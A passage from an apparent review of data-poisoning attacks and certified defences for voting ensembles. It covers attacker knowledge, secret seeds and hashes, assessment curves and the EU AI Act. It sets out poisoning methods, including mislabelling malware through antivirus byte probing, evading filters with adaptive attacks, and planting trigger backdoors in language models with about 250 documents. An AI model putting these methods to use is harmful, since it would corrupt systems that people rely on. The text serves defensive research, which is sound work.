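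| What the attacker lacks | Image classifier | Malware detector |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (white-box) | 70% | 50% |
| The exact model or its settings | 65–67% | 33–35% |
| Part of the training data (30% of images, 90% of apps) | 68% | 27% |
| About 40% of the features | 63% | 12% |
| Most features (66% for images, 80% for apps) | 71% | 3% |
| Control over part of the features (50% for images, about 60% for apps) | 71% | 32% |

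Secrecy did almost nothing to protect the image classifier, and with only 100 targets, differences of a few points may be chance. For the malware detector, hiding the features helped far more than hiding the algorithm. When attackers knew only a fifth of the features, 79% of their attacks succeeded on their own substitute model but only 3% succeeded on the real detector. An attacker who relies on a poor substitute may therefore also overestimate the chance of success.

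Suciu and colleagues attacked one ensemble, a random forest that predicts which organisations will suffer a data breach. The attacker had full knowledge and could alter at most 50 records in a training set of about 1,150. The attack succeeded 5% of the time when the attacker had little control over the features that track an organisation's record over time, such as its appearances on blacklists, and 63% of the time when the attacker had more control over them. The experiment did not include an attacker with less knowledge, so it can't show whether secrecy would have protected the forest.

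### What an outsider can work out

The opposing view is that most of a system's design is easy to find or guess. Many providers use a standard library and keep its default settings, so an attacker who guesses "a random forest from scikit-learn" may get the number of trees, the splitting rule and the sampling method right at once. Similarly, Suciu and colleagues found that hiding a neural network's architecture barely helped, and they note that an attacker can choose from many open-source architectures.

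Training data can be public too, like the EMBER collection of Windows programs. Severi and colleagues gave their attacker that data but not the model, which was a boosted ensemble. The attacker used a neural network as a substitute for it, and most of the malware containing the trigger still got past the ensemble.

Against an ensemble, the attacker can use substitutes trained with many different seeds, as described earlier. This should work best when the attack depends on something that all the versions learn. If it depends on chance features of one training set, the attacker has to train the substitutes on that set.

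### Two games that differ in one step

Deng, Garg and colleagues (2020), in *A Separation Result Between Data-oblivious and Data-aware Poisoning Attacks*, isolate the value of seeing the training data. They define two games between an attacker and a challenger, who runs the learner. In the data-oblivious game, the attacker submits $k$ poisoned examples before the challenger draws $n$ clean examples from a fixed distribution. In the data-aware game, the attacker sees the clean examples before choosing the poisoned ones. The games are otherwise the same, and in both the attacker knows the learning algorithm and the data distribution.

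Their main theorem concerns feature selection, for example finding which of thousands of genes are related to a disease. The learner is LASSO, a form of linear regression that chooses the weights

$$\hat\theta=\arg\min_{\theta}\;\frac1n\lVert Y-X\theta\rVert_2^2+\frac{2\lambda}{n}\lVert\theta\rVert_1,$$

where each row of $X$ contains one patient's features, $Y$ contains the outcomes, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of a penalty on the sizes of the weights. The penalty makes most weights exactly zero, and LASSO selects the features whose weights are not. The attacker wins if the poison changes which features it selects.

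The theorem holds for any number of poisoned examples and any two probabilities. With 1% and 99%, for example, there is a feature-selection problem that LASSO usually solves correctly on clean data, but where no data-oblivious attacker succeeds more than 1% of the time and some data-aware attacker succeeds at least 99% of the time.

The proof relies on chance correlations in the training data. If a dataset has 300 patients and 500,000 irrelevant features, a typical feature has a correlation of about 0.04 with the outcome, but the strongest has a correlation close to 0.3 by chance. LASSO comes close to selecting that feature, so a few poisoned examples are enough to make LASSO select it. An attacker who sees the data can look for this feature, but one who knows only the distribution has to guess, because every irrelevant feature is equally likely to be the vulnerable one. The game also limits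 the size of each poisoned example, so the attacker can't target all the features at once.

Deng and colleagues tested this on synthetic data of that size. Every attacker used poisoned examples in which one chosen feature and the outcome were both 1. What an attacker had seen affected only the choice of feature. Attackers who saw none of the data needed far more poisoned examples than those who saw all of it, and the attack improved gradually as attackers saw more.

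On two genetic datasets, with 171 and 187 patients and thousands of genes, even an attacker who saw half the data could not identify the most vulnerable gene. On handwritten digits, where the features are the pixels, seeing a much smaller share of the data was enough to help the attacker. Deng and colleagues attribute this to the digits being less noisy. Unlike real patterns, coincidences in one half of a small, noisy dataset often don't appear in the other half.

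These results favour an attacker who doesn't care which feature LASSO selects. Seeing the data should help a company less if it wants LASSO to select one particular gene, because it can't switch to a more vulnerable one.

Deng and colleagues also prove a result for classification. The learner must find a line that separates two classes of points in a plane, and the poison makes up a share $\epsilon$ of the data. A data-aware attacker can cause an error of order $\epsilon$, but a data-oblivious attacker only of order $\epsilon^2$. If the constants were 1, the errors for $\epsilon=0.1$ would be 10% and 1%. However, the data-oblivious attacker in this theorem also doesn't know where the true line is. An attacker who knew the line could aim the poison almost as well without seeing any data, so we can conclude little from the result about a spammer who knows what spam looks like.

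Kerckhoffs's principle allows this kind of secrecy, because the algorithm is public and only the outcome of a random draw is secret. Deng and colleagues compare it to the secret randomness that cryptography uses. Training data is a poor key in one respect, though, because a provider can replace a leaked cryptographic key in seconds but can't collect a new set of mail every time someone copies the old one.

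### Random subsampling instead of hidden data

A provider with plenty of data may not need to hide it. *Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent* (Blanc and Valiant, 2024) proves that if an algorithm withstands attackers who can't see the sample, a defender can make it withstand attackers who can. The defender collects a much larger sample and runs the algorithm on a random part of it. Blanc and Valiant conclude that keeping data private does not add much robustness.

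If the original algorithm needs $n$ examples, the proof requires a much larger number, of order $n^4$ multiplied by further factors. For 100 examples, that is on the order of 100 million before those factors. Blanc and Valiant also show that some increase is unavoidable for certain tasks, such as estimating how many different values a source produces. If the source picks evenly among 10,000 values, about two pairs will match in 200 draws, and the number of matches shows roughly how many values there are. An attacker who sees the sample can make the source look much more varied by deleting one example from each pair, only 1% of the data, but an attacker who can't see it doesn't know which examples to delete.

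The method still needs one secret, the random draw. An attacker who may change 1% of 100 million examples can change a million of them. If the attacker knew in advance which 100 the learner would use, they could poison all 100.

Randomness can also help when the attacker sees it. *On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning* (2022) proved that learners without randomness can fail against targeted attacks when no available model fits the data perfectly. It left open whether randomness would help, either hidden from the attacker or visible. *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* (Chornomaz, Koren and colleagues, 2025) showed that it does. If the attacker corrupts a share $\eta$ of the examples, a randomised learner can keep its error within about $\sqrt{d\eta}$ of the best available model's, ignoring logarithmic factors, where $d$ measures how flexible the set of available models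 is. The guarantee holds even if the attacker sees all the learner's random bits. This is possible because a task that defeats one fixed learner need not defeat most of the learners that the random bits could have produced.

### The secrets an ensemble could keep

None of these theorems is about voting ensembles, and no experiment seems to have measured how much it helps to hide an ensemble's seed, hash function or data. The discussion below therefore relies on arithmetic and argument.

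For bagging, the natural thing to keep secret is the seed that decides which examples go into which sample. In the earlier example with 100 members, each trained on a random 500 of 10,000 examples, an attacker who knows the samples can affect a majority of members with four or five deletions. Without the seed, the attacker has to delete examples blindly. Each deletion misses a given member with probability 0.95, so the attacker needs about 14 deletions, roughly three times as many, before the expected number of affected members passes half.

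An attacker can sometimes guess the seed or find it by trying every value. Engineers often fix the seed so that they can repeat their results, and they tend to pick numbers like 0 or 42. Even a random 32-bit seed has only about 4.3 billion possible values. If the provider publishes every member's vote, an attacker with the training data can train one member with each possible seed and see which seed reproduces that member's votes. At a hundredth of a second per seed, this takes about 500 days on one processor, or one day on 500 processors. The provider can avoid the problem by drawing a new, longer seed after it has finished collecting data, because the attacker then has to write the poison before the seed exists.

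If an ensemble divides its data by a hash function, the provider can mix a secret key into the hash so that an attacker can't tell which member a new message will reach. In the earlier example of 50 members voting 30 to 15 to 5 for spam, eight well-aimed messages might overturn the result. If the messages landed at random, the attacker would need about 14, even assuming full control of every member they reached. The attacker can still learn the assignments one message at a time by sending a message, waiting for the next retraining and watching which member's vote changes. Each test reveals only where that message goes, but the attacker can reuse the message unless the provider changes the key.

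Keeping the training data secret could hide which predictions have narrow vote margins, much as it hides the vulnerable features in LASSO. But the training data is the hardest of these secrets to keep, because senders and recipients have copies of the provider's mail, users supply many of its labels, and some attacks infer from a model's outputs whether it was trained on a particular example. An attacker with one fixed target may not need the real data, since a substitute ensemble trained on similar mail can estimate the margin on that target.

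The certificates for ensembles that divide data by a hash need none of these secrets, because they hold even for the worst placement of the poison. The certificate for randomised bagging needs a seed that is either secret or drawn after the data are fixed, because its estimate of the vote shares is reliable only if the draw is random with respect to the data. An attacker who knew the seed in advance could place examples to make the samples unrepresentative.

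### Attacks that need less knowledge

Some recent attacks work without much of the knowledge a white-box attacker has. The regression attacker in *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* (Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues, 2026) lacks only knowledge of the defence. This attacker knows the training data, the features, the model and its objective, and prepares the poison against an unprotected model. The attacker optimises the poisoned examples both to increase the model's error and to be hard to detect.

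The same poison got past published defences that the attacker had not planned for, and some of those defences left the model worse off than no defence at all. Defences that discard outliers or examples that the model fits badly have trouble catching poison that looks ordinary. But each ordinary-looking example does less damage, so the attacker needs more of them. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues think an attacker could supply enough when, for instance, many sensors come from the same supplier and share a weakness. They concede that an attacker who knew the defence might do better.

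The attacker in *Weaponizing Ground Truth* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) knows nothing about the target model, including its features, data and training procedure. The attack works because developers of malware detectors often take their labels from antivirus programs. These programs tend to look for specific byte patterns, while a learned detector responds to the file as a whole. A small change to a file can therefore flip its label but leave it looking almost the same to the detector.

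The attacker finds the bytes that matter by overwriting half of the remaining search range, submitting the file to the antivirus program and checking whether the verdict changes. Repeating this narrows the range to a single byte. Overwriting such bytes makes malware look harmless to the antivirus program, while inserting suspicious byte sequences into a harmless program makes it look malicious. The attacker then submits many slightly different copies, hoping that developers will collect them with their false labels.

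Yang and colleagues tested 60 target files with labels from 13 antivirus programs. These labels also formed a sort of ensemble, and the attacker fooled all 13 programs by combining changes aimed at different ones. Eight kinds of detector trained on the poisoned data misclassified the original targets 92% of the time on average, although the poison for each target was 0.06% of the training data. The strongest of six defences lowered this to 82%. On VirusTotal, a public service that runs many antivirus programs, the researchers could get harmless files labelled as malware. They also greatly reduced the number of programs that recognised the malware, which suggests that malware could be labelled harmless, but this evidence is weaker.

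If a provider divided such data among the members of an ensemble, the near-copies would spread across them. In a training set of 100,000 files, 0.06% is 60 files, enough to give most members of a 50-member ensemble at least one. Nobody has tested whether one or two copies would be enough to change a member's prediction, but an attacker could try it without knowing the hash.

Backdooring a language model may take even less knowledge. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, using more clean text for the larger models. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then random gibberish. With 250 such documents in the training data, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger and wrote normally without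 it. The attack failed when only 100 were used.

For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. Earlier work assumed that an attacker controls a fixed share, such as 0.1%, which for this model would mean about 155,000 documents of the same length. An attacker who relies on a roughly constant number of documents doesn't need to know the model's size or how much other text it will learn from. Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they fine-tuned an existing model to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger. In a separate test, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German.

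Suppose 20 language models each learned from a separate part of the data and then voted, and each still needed 250 poisoned documents to acquire the backdoor. An attacker who knew the hash could aim 2,750 documents at 11 models and control the majority, while one who didn't would need about 5,000, spread over all 20. In this example, dividing the data would protect the ensemble far more than hiding the hash, since it would raise the number of documents needed at least elevenfold and secrecy would not quite double it again. This is only an extrapolation, because Souly and colleagues trained single models.

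## How is this threat model used to assess a system?

A provider can't know in advance how much an attacker will find out, so a single test is a poor measure of its ensemble's safety. The provider can attack its own system several times, giving the simulated attacker more knowledge each time, and compare the damage with the limit guaranteed by a certificate.

### Before the first attack

The provider first lists everything that outside data passes through before it affects a prediction. For the mail filter, the list consists of the mailboxes that supply the messages, the users who label them, any step that discards messages before training, the hash function, the members and the vote. If the members start from a pretrained model, that model belongs on the list too. In *SoK*, a review of how researchers test backdoor defences, Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) note that people who download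 such a model may have no access to its training data.

Leaving a step off the list can invalidate a certificate, as happened with the risk scores of Bena and colleagues. If the provider discards the 5% of messages farthest from the average before splitting the rest among the members, one inserted message can change which others the provider discards, and so affect several members instead of one. A filter that checks each message on its own, such as a list of blocked senders, doesn't cause this problem.

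The provider then writes down the attacker's goal, budget and powers, and marks each item of knowledge listed earlier as known or unknown to the attacker. The description needs to be precise enough for someone else to repeat the test, such as "knows the code, the hash function and the training mail, and can insert up to 50 emails labelled 'legitimate'", because "white-box" alone is too vague.

### Attacks with more and more knowledge

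The simplest attacker inserts poison at random. A more capable attacker uses the data but not the learner, for instance by copying the target message. A white-box attacker tests candidate poison on a copy of the learner, and an adaptive attacker also accounts for how the training data is split, how the ensemble votes, and any filter.

The weak attacks are worth keeping even though the strong ones should do more damage. If the goal, budget and data stay the same, comparing the attacks shows how much each piece of knowledge helps the attacker. The weak attacks also reveal mistakes, because a white-box attack that does less damage than random poison must be badly built. Sometimes a defence also fails against an attack that looks too simple to matter. In tests by Abad and colleagues, a backdoor with a plain visible patch succeeded 93.8% of the time against a defence that clusters the training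 data.

### Two curves for one ensemble

In an invented example, a provider trains a spam filter with 50 members, each on a separate part of 20,000 messages, and a tied vote counts as "legitimate". A spammer wants one particular spam message delivered and can insert emails labeled "legitimate" into the training data. The provider tries 200 spam messages as targets, each with its own poison. Without poison, the filter catches 95% of them.

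The random attacker inserts ordinary spam with false labels, and the second attacker inserts near-copies of the target. The white-box attacker chooses emails by testing them on a single filter trained on all the mail. The adaptive attacker uses the hash function to send each email to a member that is close to changing its vote. The table gives the percentage of targets that the filter still catches.

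| Emails inserted | Random | Near-copies | White-box | Adaptive | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95 | 95 | 95 | 95 | 95 |
| 5 | 95 | 95 | 94 | 93 | 85 |
| 10 | 95 | 94 | 92 | 88 | 70 |
| 20 | 95 | 92 | 87 | 79 | 40 |
| 50 | 94 | 86 | 72 | 52 | 0 |
| 100 | 92 | 77 | 55 | 26 | 0 |

The last column comes from counting votes. If the members vote 40 to 10 that a target is spam, it is safe against 14 emails, because a fifteenth could produce a tie. Even a unanimous vote is safe against only 24 emails, so the certified share is zero for 25 or more.

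Plotted against the number of emails, the last two columns form a bracket. Let $a(r)$ be the share still caught under the strongest attack found with $r$ emails, $c(r)$ the certified share, and $w(r)$ the share still caught under the most harmful attack that exists. Then

$$c(r)\;\le\;w(r)\;\le\;a(r).$$

With ten emails, the adaptive attack causes a loss of 7 percentage points, and the certificate guarantees that no attack can cause a loss of more than 25. The worst case could lie anywhere in that range, and the midpoint is no better a guess than any other value. With 50 emails, the certificate no longer limits the possible loss, so the provider knows only that the worst case is at least 43 points. If the provider had tested only random poison, it would have reported a loss of one point.

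A stronger attack lowers the upper curve. The lower curve can be raised by a certificate that uses the members' learning procedure, like the one from Mohgaonkar and colleagues, but not by running more attacks, even if they all fail. *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (2024) makes a related distinction between general defences, which try to bound the effect of any attack strategy, and popular defences that learn to reject poison made by known attacks.

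Both curves must describe the same kind of attack. The last column of the table is the certified fraction from *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation*. This measure treats each input separately, which suits the invented case because every target gets its own poison. For an availability attack, it is still a valid lower bound, but it can make the bracket wider than necessary.

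The two curves also have to cover the same budgets. In Ghitu and Wicker's backdoor test, the success of an attack promoting the subject of immigration fell from 9.1% for a single model to zero for the ensemble, and from 15.7% to zero when the models chose their words more randomly. But the attacker altered a tenth of the preference data, and a vote of 20 models can certify at most ten changes, so the experiment gives an upper curve where there is no lower one. A bracket would also require attacks with ten changes or fewer.

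### Easy and hard targets

Researchers usually test targeted attacks on randomly chosen targets and report the average success rate. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, show that this average can conceal large differences between targets. Their white-box attacker makes barely visible changes to 1% of the CIFAR-10 training images, leaves the labels correct, and tries to make the model assign one test image to a chosen wrong class. On 100 pictures of planes, with nine wrong classes for each, the attack succeeded 79% of the time. It succeeded in all eight trials for 59% of these 900 combinations, but less than 40% of the time for 17% of them.

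To find the hard targets without running an attack, Xu and colleagues trained 100 networks on clean data and recorded their predictions after each of 40 passes through it. They score each test image by the share of these 4,000 predictions that are correct,

$$\text{EPA}=\frac{1}{MN}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\{f_{m,n}(x)=y\},$$

where $f_{m,n}$ is network $m$ after pass $n$, $M$ is 100 and $N$ is 40. (EPA stands for ergodic prediction accuracy.) Among the planes, the attack succeeded 47% of the time on the 50 images with the highest scores and 94% of the time on the 50 with the lowest. A network's confidence at the end of training was no substitute. In one comparison, the images that were easier to poison had slightly higher final confidence.

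Part of the gap between 47% and 94% may be trivial, because clean networks often misclassify images with low scores and sometimes already put them in the class the attacker wants. This happened in 1,135 of 9,000 combinations. Xu and colleagues excluded these when they compared wrong classes, but apparently not when they measured this gap. The score also identifies extreme cases better than it ranks ordinary ones. Over 200 randomly chosen planes, its correlation with the attack's success was only −0.14, though it was −0.51 for a second attack. On a harder dataset with 200 classes, the images with the lowest scores were sometimes the hardest to poison. Xu and colleagues suspect that 500 training images per class were too few for the networks to learn the classes properly.

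Poisoning more data did not erase the differences between images. In another test, the success rate on the ten hardest images rose only from 64% to 73% when the attacker poisoned 5% of the data instead of 1%. On the ten easiest, it was still 70% when the attacker poisoned just 0.1%.

Xu and colleagues recommend judging an attack by the hardest targets. For a defender, the right targets depend on how much choice the attacker has. A spammer can write twenty versions of an advertisement and send whichever is easiest to get through, so the provider should look at its most vulnerable predictions. The contractor who wants to hide one rival's bid cannot change that message. The provider can sort targets roughly by the ensemble's vote margin on clean data, which shows which predictions are close, and draw a separate curve for each range of margins.

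Xu and colleagues also calculate what they call a lower bound on the poison budget, which is the least poison that could produce one particular set of parameters that makes the network misclassify the target. Other parameters might cause the same error with less poison, so this number can't replace a certificate.

### How common are weak assessments?

Abad and colleagues read 183 papers on backdoor defences, most of them from nine leading conferences between 2018 and 2025. About 58% considered an adaptive attacker, meaning one who knows the defence, and the share was higher at security conferences (67%) than at AI conferences (55%). These figures don't fit the claim in their introduction that researchers "almost never" test against such attackers. But the count includes any paper that considered an adaptive attacker, regardless of how well it did so, and Tramèr and colleagues broke thirteen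 defences whose inventors had tried adaptive attacks.

Old attacks were also common, and the newest of the five that the papers used most dates from 2021. About 73% of the defences were tested on MNIST or CIFAR-10, and only about a fifth on ImageNet-1K, which has more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes. The review covers only backdoor defences, mostly for images, so the percentages could differ for voting ensembles.

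Abad and colleagues then ran more than 3,000 experiments on 15 defences. They used each defence's default settings because most papers had found their settings by trial and error and gave no rule for choosing them in a new situation. A defence's success against an attack varied greatly between datasets. On ImageNet-1K, only one defence both stopped the backdoors and kept the model accurate. Abad and colleagues acknowledge that the default settings probably made some defences look worse than they are.

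A defence can also stop an attack by making the model too inaccurate to be useful. On CIFAR-100, a dataset with 100 classes, one defence held the attack's success to almost zero when 1% of the data was poisoned, but accuracy on clean images was only about 3%. Accuracy was hardly better with no poisoned data. An assessment should therefore also compare the defended system with an undefended one at a budget of zero, meaning no poisoned data.

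Defenders who tune a defence on clean data can choose a threshold that discards few clean examples, but this doesn't show how much poison will get through. An attacker who knows the threshold can stay just below it. In real use, the tuning data may also be poisoned.

Training that isn't reproducible affects both curves. When Abad and colleagues repeated one experiment ten times, the attack's success fluctuated strongly for more than half of the defences, so a single run could have shown either success or failure. The certificate for separate parts also depends on reproducibility, which is why Levine and Feizi fix the seed. If two training runs on the same data can produce different members, votes may change without any poison, and the certificate doesn't count those changes.

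### Two adaptive tests from 2026

Two recent defences, neither of them a voting ensemble, were tested by their inventors against attackers who knew about the defences. These tests show what an adaptive assessment has to measure.

*TraceGuard* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) filters datasets of image-text pairs before a model trains on them. It looks for phrases that recur unusually often and for pairs whose image and text have very different neighbours. Against 19 attacks that were not adapted to it, it removed on average 98.4% of the poisoned examples and 5.4% of the clean ones.

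For the adaptive test, Li and colleagues gave the attacker complete knowledge of the filter. The attacker slightly changed the pixels of the poisoned pictures to make them fit in better with their neighbours, replaced one repeated phrase with two, four or eight alternatives, or did both. The amount of poison stayed the same. The table shows some of the results, averaged over three training runs, for BadCLIP++, an attack on image classification, and Text-Guided Backdoor, an attack on image search.

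| Attack | Poison removed | Success without the filter | Success with the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadCLIP++, original | 100% | 87.4% | 4.2% |
| BadCLIP++, four phrases | 100% | 87.3% | 9.0% |
| BadCLIP++, four phrases and altered pictures | 1% | 8.1% | 10.2% |
| Text-Guided Backdoor, original | 100% | 26.5% | 1.6% |
| Text-Guided Backdoor, two phrases | 12.7% | 33.9% | 16.5% |

The success rate without the filter is needed to tell whether poison that evades the filter still works. In the third row, the attacker evades the filter almost completely, but the changes also stop the attack from working. In the last row, the poison gets past the filter and still works. The rise from 26.5% to 33.9% in that row may be chance, because success without the filter varied widely between runs (a standard deviation of 19 points).

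The attacker knew everything but tried only a short list of changes, and did not search for the poison that would do the most damage after filtering. Such a search might vary the amount of poison. In the main test of BadCLIP++, the filter found all the poison, which made up about 0.3% of the data, judging by the reported removal rates. When Li and colleagues resampled the data to vary this share, the filter missed all the poison at each of the four shares they tried below 5%. An attacker who knows the filter could look in advance for conditions in which it fails.

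*Detect, Unlearn, Restore* (Thota and Nilizadeh, 2026) describes two defences for models that summarise text. The first takes the 20% of training examples that most influence the model, checks them for signs of poisoning such as reversed sentiment or toxic language, and trains the model to undo the effect of the flagged examples. The second is for models already trained on data the defender can't see. The defender makes small changes to the opening sentences of documents and measures how much more often the summaries leave those sentences out.

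Thota and Nilizadeh say their attackers know about the defences, but do not say which settings or thresholds the attackers know. When one attacker spread the poison evenly over examples with high, medium and low influence, the first defence found 73.8% of the poison instead of 90.4%. The second defence still flagged the models, with an average score of 8.1 against a threshold of 7.5. When another attacker combined several kinds of poison, the first defence still found 85.9% of it. The third adaptive test moved the changes from the opening sentences to the middle and end of the documents. The defender chooses those documents, so this seems to test the defender's method rather than a new way to poison the data.

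These results are harder to interpret than those of Li and colleagues. The tables for the adaptive attacks do not show how much harm the adapted poison did without the defence, so the attacks may have been too weak to do much harm even without it. The paper is also inconsistent, since its introduction lists four adaptive attacks and reports that 78–82% of the damage was repaired, while later sections describe three attacks and report about 89–91%.

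The stated rule sets the threshold at two standard deviations above the average score for clean models, or about 6.0, which would wrongly flag about one clean model in twenty. The tests used 7.5, which completely separated the clean models from the poisoned ones, but none of the attackers searched for poison that would bring the score below that threshold. Defenders who have no clean data for the first defence are advised to treat examples with low influence as clean, but the attacker who spreads the poison evenly puts a third of it among those examples.

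### What European law requires

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act explicitly covers poisoning, but only for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's credit. It does not apply to ordinary spam filters. Providers of these high-risk systems must take measures, "where appropriate", to prevent, detect and respond to attacks that manipulate the training data or pretrained components. The measures must suit the circumstances and the risks.

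These duties do not apply yet. "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" (*The National Law Review*, July 2026) reports that an amendment moved the dates for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The later date applies to AI built into products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices.

Article 15 does not specify a poisoning budget or how much the attacker should be assumed to know. The Act leaves such details to harmonised standards and presumes that a provider who follows one meets the requirements it covers. NIST's taxonomy defines levels of attacker knowledge, but it is voluntary guidance and does not prescribe a level for testing. Under the wording of Article 15 alone, a provider could therefore describe either a test with random label flips or a test with a fully adaptive attacker as a measure against data poisoning.
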